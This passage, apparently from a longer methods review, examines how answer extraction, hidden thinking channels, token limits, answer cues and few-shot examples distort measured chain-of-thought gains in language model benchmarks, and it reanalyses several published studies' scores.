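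On these three benchmarks, the conventional figures come from label probabilities, while the judge scored written replies. The comparison therefore changes how the model gives its answer as well as how the evaluator reads it. Five of the 12 templates require the model to begin with set words, such as "I have chosen option", which makes a bare letter an unlikely next token, just as it is after "Let me think step by step." This could explain much of the spread, although Hua and colleagues don't give results for each template.

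On two open-ended benchmarks, both methods scored written replies. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the conventional score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" earns only half credit when the reference is "50 years". The judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 (0.40 in the paper's text) to 0.87. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional rule simplifies formulas and checks whether they are equivalent. The correlation was 0.96 with either this rule or the judge, so a well-made rule can give rankings as consistent as a judge's.

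A judge that approved every reply would also remove the spread, so steady scores alone don't show that a judge is accurate. To check accuracy, Hua and colleagues had three students mark 600 replies from each benchmark. Agreement between the judge and the students' majority, measured by kappa (1 is perfect), was 0.98 to 1.00 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and 0.67 on NarrativeQA, about the same as agreement among the students. The check covers only one model per benchmark, but it makes a lenient judge an unlikely explanation of the multiple-choice results.

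This judge has less opportunity than xFinder to work out an answer itself, because its prompt includes the correct answer and an instruction not to solve the question. Having the answer might still lead it to interpret a vague reply too generously. The students also had the answer key and could have made the same mistake, but they were told to mark ambiguous replies as wrong.

Other judges are far less reliable. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) had several models grade replies to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. Qwen3 32B's replies scored 3.1% with a judge based on the same model, 49.5% with one based on Qwen3 14B, and 93.9% with one based on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Researchers therefore have to measure a judge's agreement with people for each judge and task.

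Individual answers can also change while the average stays steady. According to the students' marks, Gemma 2 was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA questions. Because the templates allowed explanations, the judge's scores can't serve as no-reasoning baselines unless someone checks that each answer came before any explanation.

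### Finding the answer after long reasoning

Reasoning models write much longer replies, and extraction errors can then hide a large part of the CoT gain. Jo and colleagues ran five reasoning models on MMLU with a limit of 4,096 tokens and tried five extraction rules. One reply from Qwen3 32B ended with the full text of an option, which included a unit written as "C", so a rule that takes the last single capital letter returned option C. Another rule missed the conclusion because of the mathematical formatting around it and returned an answer from earlier in the reasoning. Questions that ask for the incorrect option also cause errors, because a rule that searches for "correct answer" may find an option that the model was ruling out.

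As an alternative, which they call answer regeneration, they gave each model its original prompt and its own reasoning, added "Answer:", and compared the letters' probabilities. The table compares this method with the best of the five rules for each model. The direct scores come from label scoring without reasoning.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning, best rule | Reasoning, regenerated | Gain by rule | Gain by regeneration |
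|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 78.4% | 82.1% | 87.1% | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 75.7% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.2% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.0% | 64.8% | 68.8% | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| R1-Qwen3 8B | 66.2% | 77.6% | 80.7% | 11.4 | 14.5 |

For Qwen3 32B, the rule hides more than half of the gain. It also places the model below Qwen3 14B. The rule's errors affect only the reasoned answers, so they pull the gain down. (The direct scores of the last two models may be too low for a separate reason. DeepSeek trained them to reason before they answer, so a letter may be an unlikely first token for them.)

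Unfinished reasoning explains only a small part of the difference. Qwen3 32B failed to finish on 2.8% of the questions, and 37.1% of those were already correct under the rule. Even if regeneration produced correct answers to all the others, that would account for 1.8 points of the 5-point difference, and the rest must come from finished replies.

A poor rule distorts scores much more on harder or differently formatted tasks. On GSM8K, Qwen3 32B scored 3.3% under the strict rule in a widely used evaluation program, 89.6% under a broader rule and 95.0% with regeneration. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the same model's scores ranged from 15.3% to 77.0%.

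These failures can be rare. *ABCD* (2026) also used MMLU-Pro and found that most models followed the requested answer format in about 98% of replies. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that a human reader checked 1,280 replies, most of which the extractor had marked wrong or unreadable, and found 17 errors, 10 of them on TruthfulQA. Because most of these replies had received no credit, the check could reveal points wrongly denied but few wrongly awarded.

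Regeneration has the same weakness as xFinder, since the model that produces the final letter might solve the question instead of reading the reasoning. Jo and colleagues' tests with other models as regenerators provide some evidence on whether this happens. When a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters read the reasoning of Qwen3 32B, the score was 86.3%, less than a point below the original. A model that small is very unlikely to score 86% on MMLU by itself, so nearly all the answers must have been in the reasoning.

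The results differed for R1-Llama 8B's reasoning. The three smallest regenerators scored between 67.5% and 68.9% with it, and R1-Llama itself scored 68.8%. The three Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters scored between 71.2% and 72.5%. They may have been better at reading unclear conclusions, or they may have supplied some answers from their own knowledge. Jo and colleagues recommend that the model under test regenerate its own answers, which keeps another model's knowledge out of the score. The evaluator can then also read the direct and reasoned answers in the same way, from the letters' probabilities after "Answer:".

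## Scores below chance on a two-way question

A model's score can look plausible even when many of its answers are unreadable. But on questions with only two possible answers, a score well below 50% is a warning sign of this, because guessing would get about half right.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *The illusion of reasoning*, report several scores of this kind. They tested 13 models on up to six tasks to find out whether models' written reasoning affects their answers. One task was SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 labelled 79% correctly with chain of thought and 3% without it. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, it scored 96% with chain of thought and 2% without. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi and MiniMax-M2.5 "cannot function without step-by-step prompting".

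### The case for a real inability

Basu and Chakraborty tried three direct prompts to see whether the output format could explain the low scores. One asked the model to answer with just "positive" or "negative", one specified that the output be exactly one word, and one gave the one-word rule in a system message, which sets general instructions for a conversation. Kimi scored 0% with all three on both tasks. MiniMax scored 0% to 1% on the reviews. If an unclear request had caused the low scores, a clearer one should have raised them.

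Results from other models also support their conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1 point higher on the reviews with a direct prompt than with chain of thought, Claude Opus scored 5 points higher, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 6 points lower. The direct prompt and the extractor therefore worked for at least three models, so any fault must be specific to Kimi and MiniMax or to how the experimenters ran them.

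However, the three prompts differ only in how they ask for the answer. If the software cut off the replies or looked for the answer in the wrong place, all three prompts would fail in the same way. Their similar results make an unclear request an unlikely cause, but they do not rule out a fault in how the model outputs its answer or how a program reads it.

### What guessing would score

Suppose that a model cannot tell positive reviews from negative ones without reasoning, and picks one of the two labels at random. If both labels are equally common, its expected score is 50%. The probability of getting 3 or fewer right out of 100 is

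(1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵

where the four numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3 right. A fixed preference for one label can't explain the score either. A model that always answered "negative" would score 3% only if 97 of the 100 reviews were positive.

A score this low therefore requires either answers that are consistently reversed or outputs in which the extractor finds neither label. Reversal is unlikely. To score 3% that way, Kimi would have to tell the reviews apart 97% of the time, better than it did with chain of thought, and then give the opposite label. Swapped labels in the scoring program would produce the same pattern, but they would presumably have ruined DeepSeek's and Claude's scores too. In either case of reversal, the low score would show that Kimi can classify reviews directly.

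The remaining explanation is unreadable outputs. If unreadable answers score zero and half of the readable ones are right, as guessing would produce, a score of 3% means that only 6% of the replies were readable. If Kimi did better than guessing on the readable ones, the readable share was even lower.

For the reviews, the extractor takes the last sentiment keyword in the reply, so a paragraph that ends by calling the review positive would count as "positive" even though it breaks the one-word rule. Even a reply that only repeated the instruction to choose "positive or negative" would count as "negative", and a run of such replies would score about 50%. If the extractor worked as described, nearly all of Kimi's replies must have contained neither word, as would happen if they were empty.

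MiniMax's results have the same problem and are also inconsistent. It scored 89.7% on the reviews with chain of thought, and Basu and Chakraborty report a gain of 69 points, which implies a direct score of about 21%. In the retest, it scored 0% to 1%, although one of the three prompts had the same wording as the original. That drop is too large to be random variation, so something other than the wording must have changed between the runs, such as the settings, the host or the selection of reviews. Basu and Chakraborty don't explain the difference.

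Kimi's 2% on GSM8K is a weaker warning sign than its score on the reviews, because GSM8K problems have no answer options and blind guessing would score close to zero. A model that needs to write out its working could also score close to zero, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model discussed earlier got only about 9% when it gave just an answer. Kimi's 2% could therefore reflect real inability, unreadable replies or both. But if Kimi returned nothing readable to a question about a film that needed only a one-word answer, it may have done the same with arithmetic.

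### Hidden thinking and empty replies

Kimi-K2.5 can reason in a hidden thinking channel before it replies. APIs for such models usually return the thinking in a field called "reasoning_content" and the visible reply in "content". HPC-AI, which hosts models, tells users to read the final answer from "content" but warns that some models also put part of their reasoning there.

A limit on reply length normally covers both the thinking field and the "content" field. In a thread on Hugging Face, a user asked Kimi-K2.5 whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger and allowed 329 tokens. The "content" field came back empty, and the stop reason was "length". The thinking field contained the correct answer, 9.9, followed by a plan for explaining it. Another user pointed out that the model had not finished thinking and suggested a limit of 8,192 tokens or more.

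An experimenter who expects a one-word answer might well set a limit of 10 or 50 tokens, and a higher limit when asking for reasoning. If Kimi was thinking, its direct replies would then be empty and its CoT replies complete. The direct score would be close to zero on both tasks and with every wording of the prompt, which is what Basu and Chakraborty found. They don't report their token limits, so this is only a possible explanation.

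Kimi can also return an empty reply without reaching a limit. The GitHub user toomingos reports in *Answer delivered entirely in reasoning tokens instead of content* that the model put its whole answer into the thinking field in about 19.5% of 190 messages. A fault at that rate could not produce a score of 0% to 3% by itself, but the rate may differ between hosts and prompts.

Whether Kimi reasoned before answering depends on how the experimenters accessed it. Moonshot AI's documentation describes a parameter that turns thinking on or off in Kimi-K2.5. According to Agno's *Moonshot Thinking Mode*, a guide for software developers, Kimi models reason by default. But APIYI, which resells access to the model, leaves thinking off unless the user enables it, and notes that Kimi's official site has it on by default. The same request can therefore trigger reasoning with one provider but not another.

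Basu and Chakraborty name three providers, Vultr, NanoGPT and LinkAPI, but don't say which one supplied Kimi or whether thinking was on. They report a temperature of 0, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. Moonshot AI lists the temperature of Kimi-K2.5 as fixed on its own service, so Moonshot's defaults may not apply to this experiment.

It may be harder to get a direct answer from MiniMax-M2.5. Alibaba Cloud (2026) states that the version it hosts supports only thinking mode. MiniMax (2025) says an earlier model, M2, reasons between calls to outside tools, and recommends including its past reasoning in later requests. According to Moonshot AI's current documentation, its newer K3 models also always reason, and users can only choose among three levels of effort.

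If a model has thinking turned on, raising the token limit makes its answers readable, but the "direct" score then becomes a second chain-of-thought score, so a no-reasoning baseline requires thinking to be off.

### Evidence against a simple token limit

Kimi gave short, readable answers to other requests in the same study. After each chain of thought, Basu and Chakraborty gave the model the question again with some sentences from that reasoning and asked for an answer. In one version of this test, the prompt contained the review, a single sentence of the reasoning and the words "Sentiment (positive/negative):". Kimi gave its original answer in 79.5% of these tests on the reviews and 90.9% of the corresponding tests on GSM8K.

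The token limit would not explain the zeros if these requests had the same limit and thinking setting as the direct prompts, because they should then have come back empty too. Basu and Chakraborty don't report whether the settings matched.

These test results also don't fit well with the claim that Kimi cannot answer without writing its reasoning. Its GSM8K solutions averaged 5.5 sentences, and most sentences in a solution of that length would not contain the final number. To give the original answer 90.9% of the time from one sentence, Kimi must have done much of the remaining arithmetic itself. It may have done this in hidden thinking, in visible working that the extractor skipped, or in the few forward passes needed to output a number. In the last case, it should also solve at least some of the problems with no sentence at all.

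A model may still be unable to answer without reasoning, in a narrower sense. Training may have taught it to reason before every answer so thoroughly that it produces neither label when thinking is suppressed. A user would then be right to say that the model doesn't work without reasoning. But the failure would be in producing an answer, and the score would not show whether the model can tell a good review from a bad one in a single forward pass.

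### Checks that would decide

Basu and Chakraborty report their prompts for the reviews, the extractor's rules and the number of questions, but not the share of direct replies that had a readable answer. They offer all the raw replies on request, so someone could check Kimi's 100 direct replies without rerunning the model. The table shows what each explanation predicts for those replies and for a new run with thinking off and a high token limit.

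| Explanation | Saved replies | New run on the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking used up the token limit | Empty, with "length" as the reason for stopping | Readable answers |
| The answer went to the thinking field | Empty, with a normal stop and an answer in the thinking | Readable answers |
| The model ignored the format | Text with neither label | Probably still unreadable |
| The model cannot classify without reasoning | Readable labels, about half of them right | About 50% |

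The reported scores already conflict with the last row, unless the inability is the narrower kind that stops the model from producing a label. They are compatible with the other rows. If the experimenters saved only the visible text, they could not tell from an empty reply whether the model hit a token limit or put its answer in the wrong field, so they would need the new run.

The evaluator must also confirm that thinking was off in the new run. An empty thinking field is not enough evidence, so the evaluator should check that a reply of "positive" took only a few tokens. For MiniMax, the evaluator may have to run the model on their own hardware and insert an empty thinking section, although a model that always reasons may then behave oddly.

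### One-letter replies to medical questions

GPT-OSS-120B's results on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, raise a similar doubt. Basu and Chakraborty report that chain of thought raises the model's accuracy by 76 points. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the score without chain of thought can't exceed 24%, just below the 25% expected from guessing.

The two scores are not reported separately. If the model scored about 90% with chain of thought, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did (89.0%), its direct score would be about 14%. Guessing among four options would get 14 or fewer right out of 100 about 0.5% of the time. The below-chance test is weaker here than for Kimi, because the direct score is uncertain and chance is lower.

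The other reason for doubt is that GPT-OSS often answered with a single letter even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty report in their text that 62% of its MedQA responses were single letters, but a table in their appendix implies 48%. In the one example they show, about a man with bladder cancer who develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy, the model correctly replied "D". If many of these one-letter replies were correct, it is odd that a prompt asking for one letter would bring accuracy below 25%.

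GPT-OSS returns its thinking in a separate field from its normal reply, and users can adjust how much it thinks, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking for open models*. A visible reply of one token may therefore follow hundreds of tokens of hidden reasoning, so it doesn't show that the model can answer medical questions in one forward pass. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that such brevity may be the strongest sign that a model takes shortcuts. They don't report what was in the thinking field, so we can't tell from their evidence whether the model took a shortcut or produced a long hidden chain of thought.

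Hidden thinking and a token limit could explain why GPT-OSS lost only 6 points on the film reviews but 76 on MedQA. A short review may need only a little thinking, which could fit within the limit, while thinking through a patient's case history could exceed it. But medical questions are also harder, so a real need for reasoning would also make the loss larger on MedQA.

The MedQA comparison also uses different sets of questions for the two prompts. Basu and Chakraborty took direct accuracy from 100 questions and CoT accuracy from their experiment on reasoning steps, which excluded replies with fewer than two steps. The CoT score for GPT-OSS therefore leaves out its one-letter replies, about half of the total. A fair comparison would score both prompts on the same questions and count every reply.

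### A parser error that looked like reasoning

Unreadable and misread answers can also distort *step necessity*, the main measure in Basu and Chakraborty's study. Step necessity is the percentage of sentences in a chain of thought whose removal changes the model's answer. They take a high value as a sign that the model uses its written reasoning, and a low value as a sign that individual sentences don't matter.

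They found and corrected one such error. In AG News, a model sorts news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their first extractor searched each reply for the topics in a fixed order, starting with "world". Claude Opus often used the word in passing, for example in "real-world implications", so the extractor returned "world" for 475 of its 497 replies. Claude's accuracy appeared to be 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 86% with the corrected extractor, which looks for a topic in the last three lines and, if it finds none, takes the last topic named anywhere in the reply.

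Step necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%. The false 73% probably arose because the extractor misread Claude's long original answer as "world" but correctly read the shorter answers it gave after a sentence was removed, so the answer seemed to change on every article about another topic. If the error had gone unnoticed, Claude would have seemed to depend heavily on each step. Basu and Chakraborty disclose the error and warn that extraction faults can be mistaken for findings about reasoning.

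Some of their remaining results have the same combination of low accuracy and high step necessity. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.6% on AG News, with 75.8% step necessity, and 41.6% on MedQA, with 64.6% step necessity. Basu and Chakraborty attribute these scores to the model's wrong conclusions, not to extraction errors. They may have checked the replies, but they don't report a readable-answer rate that would let others confirm this explanation.

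MiniMax's step necessity is doubtful for another reason. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed under three treatments of the written reasoning. The middle column is 100 minus sufficiency, Basu and Chakraborty's term for the percentage of cases in which a single sentence recovers the original answer.

| Model and task | One sentence removed | Only one sentence kept | Sentences shuffled |
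|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, film reviews | 37.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GSM8K | 28.4% | 29.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4, GSM8K | 8.8% | 19.7% | 2.5% |

MiniMax's GSM8K solutions averaged almost 12 sentences. If the model relied on them, keeping only one sentence should change its answers far more often than removing one, as happened with GPT-5.4. Instead, all three treatments changed MiniMax's answers at nearly the same rate. A fixed share of unreadable replies would produce this pattern if the software counted each one as a changed answer and the model otherwise solved the problem from scratch.

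A sharper test uses artificial reviews, each with one word that gives away the sentiment. On these, removing a sentence changed MiniMax's answer 100% of the time. If the model had been left guessing between two labels, it would have kept its original answer about half the time, so this result is again below chance. Unreadable replies are a natural explanation here also, but they can't account for every change, because Basu and Chakraborty print an example from the ordinary reviews in which MiniMax's answer changed from "negative" to "positive".

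Basu and Chakraborty classify chain of thought as helpful if it adds more than 20 points, and steps as important if step necessity exceeds 20%. They found no case in which steps were important but chain of thought didn't help, and they take this as support for their classification. MiniMax's step necessity when labelling film reviews was 37.1%. If that figure is correct and its true direct accuracy is 70% or higher, which would be unremarkable for this task, MiniMax belongs in the category they found empty.

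## Few-shot examples and direct answers to arithmetic problems

Solved examples in the prompt can prevent many unreadable replies because they show the model what an answer should look like. The first chain-of-thought (CoT) experiments used them for both direct and CoT prompts. In one example from Wei and colleagues, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The direct version gives only "The answer is 11." The CoT version first explains that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then gets a new problem about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. In their illustration, the model answers 27 after the direct example, but after the CoT example it writes out both steps and reaches the correct answer, 9.

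They used one set of eight examples for nearly all their arithmetic tests. The table shows the results for PaLM 540B, a Google model.

| Problems | Direct | CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one step) | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.0 |
| MultiArith (several steps) | 42.2% | 94.7% | 52.5 |
| GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39.0 |

PaLM scored 94.1% on the one-step problems, so it must have given readable direct answers to nearly all of them. GSM8K answers are also numbers, so a format fault could explain the 17.9% score on GSM8K only if it appeared mainly on longer problems. That is possible, since a model may start explaining when a problem is hard, but the fault would have to affect a very large share of the replies. In preliminary tests, increasing the number of direct examples from 8 to 16 did not raise the direct score to the CoT score.

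The smaller models' scores are less trustworthy. On a task that asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, two smaller GPT models scored 0.0% with direct examples, where guessing would give about 50%. One of them scored 26.9% with chain of thought, a large apparent gain that still left it far below chance. Examples evidently don't guarantee readable answers. The same problem affects the well-known finding that chain of thought hurts small models. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options, the smallest version of Google's LaMDA fell from 23.5% to 8.3% with chain of thought, below the 20% expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often didn't write a final answer that could be parsed, so part of this harm is a format artifact.

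### What the early controls rule out

Wei and colleagues also varied the kind of output the examples demonstrated. The table gives results for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K and MAWPS, a collection of simpler problems that includes SingleOp and MultiArith.

| What the examples contain | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
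| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |

Having the model write only an equation before its answer tests whether chain of thought helps only because the model writes down the calculation. On GSM8K, the equation did not help, because LaMDA often couldn't turn the story into a correct one. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a game and 25% more in the second. The model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, but the correct total is 9. On MAWPS, the equation produced nearly half of the gain from full chain of thought, so allowing equations in a "direct" condition would have overstated that baseline by about 7 points.

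The dots test whether extra tokens before the answer are enough to improve the score. The examples contained as many dots as the necessary equation had characters, and the score did not improve. This rules out extra computation as the explanation for LaMDA, though not for every model, since some newer models that Greenblatt tested improved with filler.

Putting the reasoning after the answer is the most useful control for a no-reasoning baseline. The model sees the same worked solutions in the prompt but has to answer before it writes anything else. This version scored about the same as the answer-only version, which suggests that the solutions don't help just by clarifying the task or activating relevant knowledge. LaMDA's scores on GSM8K are so low that the comparison there covers only a few points, but MAWPS shows the same pattern.

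### Two answer cues

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, with *zero-shot* prompts, which contain no examples. For direct answers, they ended the prompt with an answer cue, a phrase for the model to complete. For chain of thought, they wrote "Let's think step by step.", let the model reason, and then added an answer cue in a second prompt.

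They tried two kinds of cue. One specifies the type of answer, as in "The answer (arabic numerals) is", "The answer (Yes or No) is" or "Among A through F, the answer is". The other is "The answer is". The CoT versions begin with "Therefore". The table includes five of their twelve tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and in Coin Flip the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone.

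| Task | Direct, typed cue | Direct, plain cue | CoT, typed cue | CoT, plain cue | Gain, typed | Gain, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 12.5% | 40.7% | 40.5% | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 22.7% | 78.7% | 79.3% | 61.0 | 56.6 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7% | 54.3% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 42.1 | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8% | 53.8% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 78.6 | 34.0 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3% | 33.6% | 67.5% | 61.8% | 18.2 | 28.2 |

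On StrategyQA, the wording of the cue changed the direct score by 41.6 points and determined whether reasoning seemed to help. Like Kimi's 3% on the film reviews, the 12.7% score is too low to come from guessing. By the same calculation, only about a quarter of the replies on StrategyQA and on Coin Flip were readable. Kojima and colleagues report the scores for both cues and state that their method brings no gain on commonsense tasks such as StrategyQA.

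With the plain cue, which works on both yes-or-no tasks, the gain on StrategyQA disappears and the gain on Coin Flip shrinks by more than half. The direct score on Coin Flip is still close to guessing, at 53.8%, so the model does seem to need written steps to track the coin.

For Date Understanding, the typed cue worked better. The questions have lettered options, and a model given only "The answer is" may write out a date instead of the letter the extractor needs. No single cue was best for every task, so an evaluator who uses one cue for a whole set of benchmarks will probably underestimate the direct score on some of them.

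The cue mattered much less on the arithmetic tasks. It changed the direct score by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on MultiArith, while the gains from CoT were about 30 and 60 points. The wording of the CoT prompt had a larger effect: on MultiArith, shortening "Let's think step by step." to "Let's think" lowered the CoT score from 78.7% to 57.5%. A poorly worded CoT prompt can therefore reduce the measured gain by more than a poorly worded direct prompt inflates it.

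### What examples teach a model that answers directly

An example answer such as "The answer is 11." shows the model that its answer should be a number, follow a set phrase, include no working, and end the reply. In a classification task, examples also show which labels the model may use. A model that has only learned to continue text may not stop after answering. Kojima and colleagues had to cut off most of their models' output at the next "Q:" because the models otherwise went on to write their own questions and answers.

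In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues found evidence that models use examples largely in this way. When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, accuracy barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped by showing the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. When a model had no other information about the labels, even examples with random English words as labels worked better than examples with no labels. The tasks did not include free-form arithmetic, where a model can't pick its answer from a short list, so the result may not fully apply there.

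The arithmetic results of Kojima and colleagues fit the idea that answer-only examples help by showing the model the form of an answer. Two such examples raised the direct-answer score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 33.7%, and eight raised it to 33.8%. On GSM8K, the score rose from 10.4% to 15.6% with either number. If the examples had taught the model how to solve problems, six more should have helped at least a little, but two are enough to show the form of an answer.

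Some of the rise may also come from the extractor, because Kojima and colleagues extracted answers differently from zero-shot and few-shot replies. They took the first number in a zero-shot reply. In a few-shot reply, they looked for the number after "The answer is" and, if the phrase was missing, searched from the end of the text. If a model answers the apple problem with "23 − 20 + 6 = 9", the zero-shot rule returns 23 and the few-shot rule returns 9.

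A fair measure of the gain from CoT uses examples in both conditions or in neither. On MultiArith, the gain is 61.0 points without examples and 59.2 points with eight (93.0% with CoT against 33.8% for direct answers). Subtracting the zero-shot direct score from the few-shot CoT score would give 75.3 points, and about 16 of those would come from the direct prompt's lack of examples.

### How examples do harm

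Badly chosen examples can make a model less accurate than no examples at all. If most of them have the same label, or several in a row do, the model tends to repeat that label. Wei and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that GPT-3's accuracy on the film reviews of SST-2 ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on the order of the examples. Arithmetic seems less affected, because its answers don't fall into a few classes. LaMDA's direct-answer score on GSM8K had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across five random orders.

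Prompt layout also affects accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues varied the formatting of few-shot prompts without changing their meaning. Writing "ANSWER - 11" instead of "Answer: 11" would be such a change. The largest difference in accuracy they found between formats was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. Most differences are presumably much smaller, but the sensitivity remained in larger models, with more examples, and after instruction training.

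How well a format worked on one model was also only weakly related to how well it worked on another, so a direct prompt tuned on one model can produce a poor baseline for others. Sclar and colleagues propose FormatSpread, which tests a sample of plausible formats and reports the range of scores without needing access to the model's weights. Running it on the direct prompt would show whether a CoT gain exceeds the spread of the direct scores.

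Examples with the wrong kind of answer can lower accuracy in the CoT condition. Kojima and colleagues placed worked examples from CommonsenseQA, which end in a letter, before mathematics problems. On AQuA, which also asks for a letter, the model scored 31.9%, against 39.0% with proper examples. On MultiArith, which asks for a number, it scored 27.0%, against 88.2% with proper examples and 78.7% with the step-by-step cue and no examples. They conclude that models mostly use examples to infer the format. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the change of subject alone can hardly explain the 61-point fall on MultiArith, since the subject also changed for AQuA, where the score fell by only 7 points.

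Finally, an example that shows working can lead the model to write out its own working in a direct condition. If the tennis-ball example ended with "5 + 6 = 11", a model might well begin its answer to the apple problem with "23 − 20". Software that stops after a few tokens, or takes the first number, would then record 23 and mark the answer wrong. Raising the token limit and taking the last number would give the model credit for an answer it worked out in writing.

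### A training gain in direct arithmetic

Under label scoring, a model has much less to learn from examples because it doesn't have to produce a readable reply. In *LoopRPT* (2026), Tang, Jiang and colleagues report MMLU scores with and without examples for Ouro 1.4B and 2.6B, which are *looped* language models. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token (up to four here), so it can compute for longer without writing. The smaller model scored 67.35% with five examples and 68.32% with none. The larger scored 73.85% with five and 73.76% with none. For Llama 3.1 8B, five examples had added about 2 points.

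The paper is mainly about a training method. Tang and colleagues trained the models on competition mathematics problems with solutions, concentrating on the tokens that were hardest to predict. At each loop, the method rewards the model for giving the correct next token a higher probability than a slowly updated copy of itself does, and penalises extra loops. The researchers then tested the models without examples or chain of thought.

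| Test | Ouro 2.6B | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct, no examples | 41.32% | 67.32% | +26.00 |
| GSM8K, CoT, three examples | 81.76% | 85.36% | +3.60 |
| MMLU, direct, no examples | 73.76% | 73.06% | −0.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct, no examples | 54.17% | 56.84% | +2.67 |

The smaller model's direct score on GSM8K rose from 29.87% to 43.52%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model's internal reasoning improved, and that chain of thought with examples overstates how well it reasons internally. But the direct test also removed the examples, so part of the 40-point difference between the untrained model's two GSM8K scores may come from the format. Tang and colleagues extracted the direct answers with a rule that requires an exact form, which they call "strict match". Jo and colleagues found that a strict rule can miss nearly all of a model's correct answers on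 GSM8K.

The training could have taught the model to do more arithmetic internally, or only to state its answer in the form the rule accepts. The steady MMLU score can't show which, because it comes from label scoring. In the same paper, after a different kind of training went wrong, the larger model's CoT score on GSM8K fell from 81.76% to 6.63%, while its MMLU score hardly moved (73.85% to 73.60%). Its accuracy in predicting the hardest tokens of mathematical text also fell only slightly, from 34.35% to 33.00%. The model may have lost the ability to write a usable solution more than the ability to calculate.

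Some evidence suggests a real improvement in computation. The new training raised accuracy on those hardest tokens from 34.35% to 37.24% on held-out problems. BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, also used strict matching, and its score rose by only 2.67 points, less than a general improvement in following the answer format should have produced. But this small gain is weak evidence against a format effect, since training on mathematics solutions may teach the form of mathematical answers and little about other kinds.

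Before training, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 71.74% on the full MATH test of competition problems but only 20.60% on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from the same dataset. A sample that large should not differ from the whole by 51 points through chance, so something in the prompt, the token limit or the scoring must have suppressed the lower score. The new method raised the MATH500 score to 37.00%, and ordinary training on the same text raised it to 29.40% without improving the CoT score on GSM8K. At least in this test, a model could gain many points by adapting to the test's format.

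The replies may also have contained written-out steps. A direct score of 41.32% is surprisingly high for such a small model. PaLM 540B, about 200 times larger, reached only 17.9% with eight examples, and Llama 3.1 8B got about 9% when it gave just an answer. Looping and better training data could account for some of the difference. But if the Ouro models sometimes wrote out steps despite the direct prompt, training on worked solutions could have made them do so more often. Tang and colleagues report accuracy for this test, but not reply lengths or the share of replies with a readable answer.

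The bookkeeping formula can be used to calculate how large a format effect would be needed to explain the rise from 41.32% to 67.32%. Suppose that unreadable answers earn nothing and that training did not change c, the accuracy among readable answers. No more than 100% of replies can have been readable after training, so c is at least 67.32%. At most 41.32 / 67.32, or about 61%, of replies were then readable before training. If the actual share was higher, better formatting alone can't explain the rise. Anyone with the saved replies could check this in minutes.

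A stronger control would give the untrained model a few answer-only examples, as Wei and colleagues did. If its direct score rose to about 67%, training had mainly taught the model something a prompt can supply. If the score stayed near 41% and the trained model kept its lead with the same examples, the evidence that training improved computation would be much stronger. One-step problems would also help, since a model that fails them under the direct prompt is failing at the format. All of these runs need an output limit of a few tokens, so that the model can't write out its working.

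Tang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on the same text, but on GSM8K they did so only with chain of thought and examples. Ordinary training left the larger model at 82.41% in that setting. Running the same control on the direct test would show whether the reward mattered or the text alone was enough. By itself, the control would not show whether the model had learned arithmetic or the format, because ordinary training could teach either.

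### When the examples carry the task

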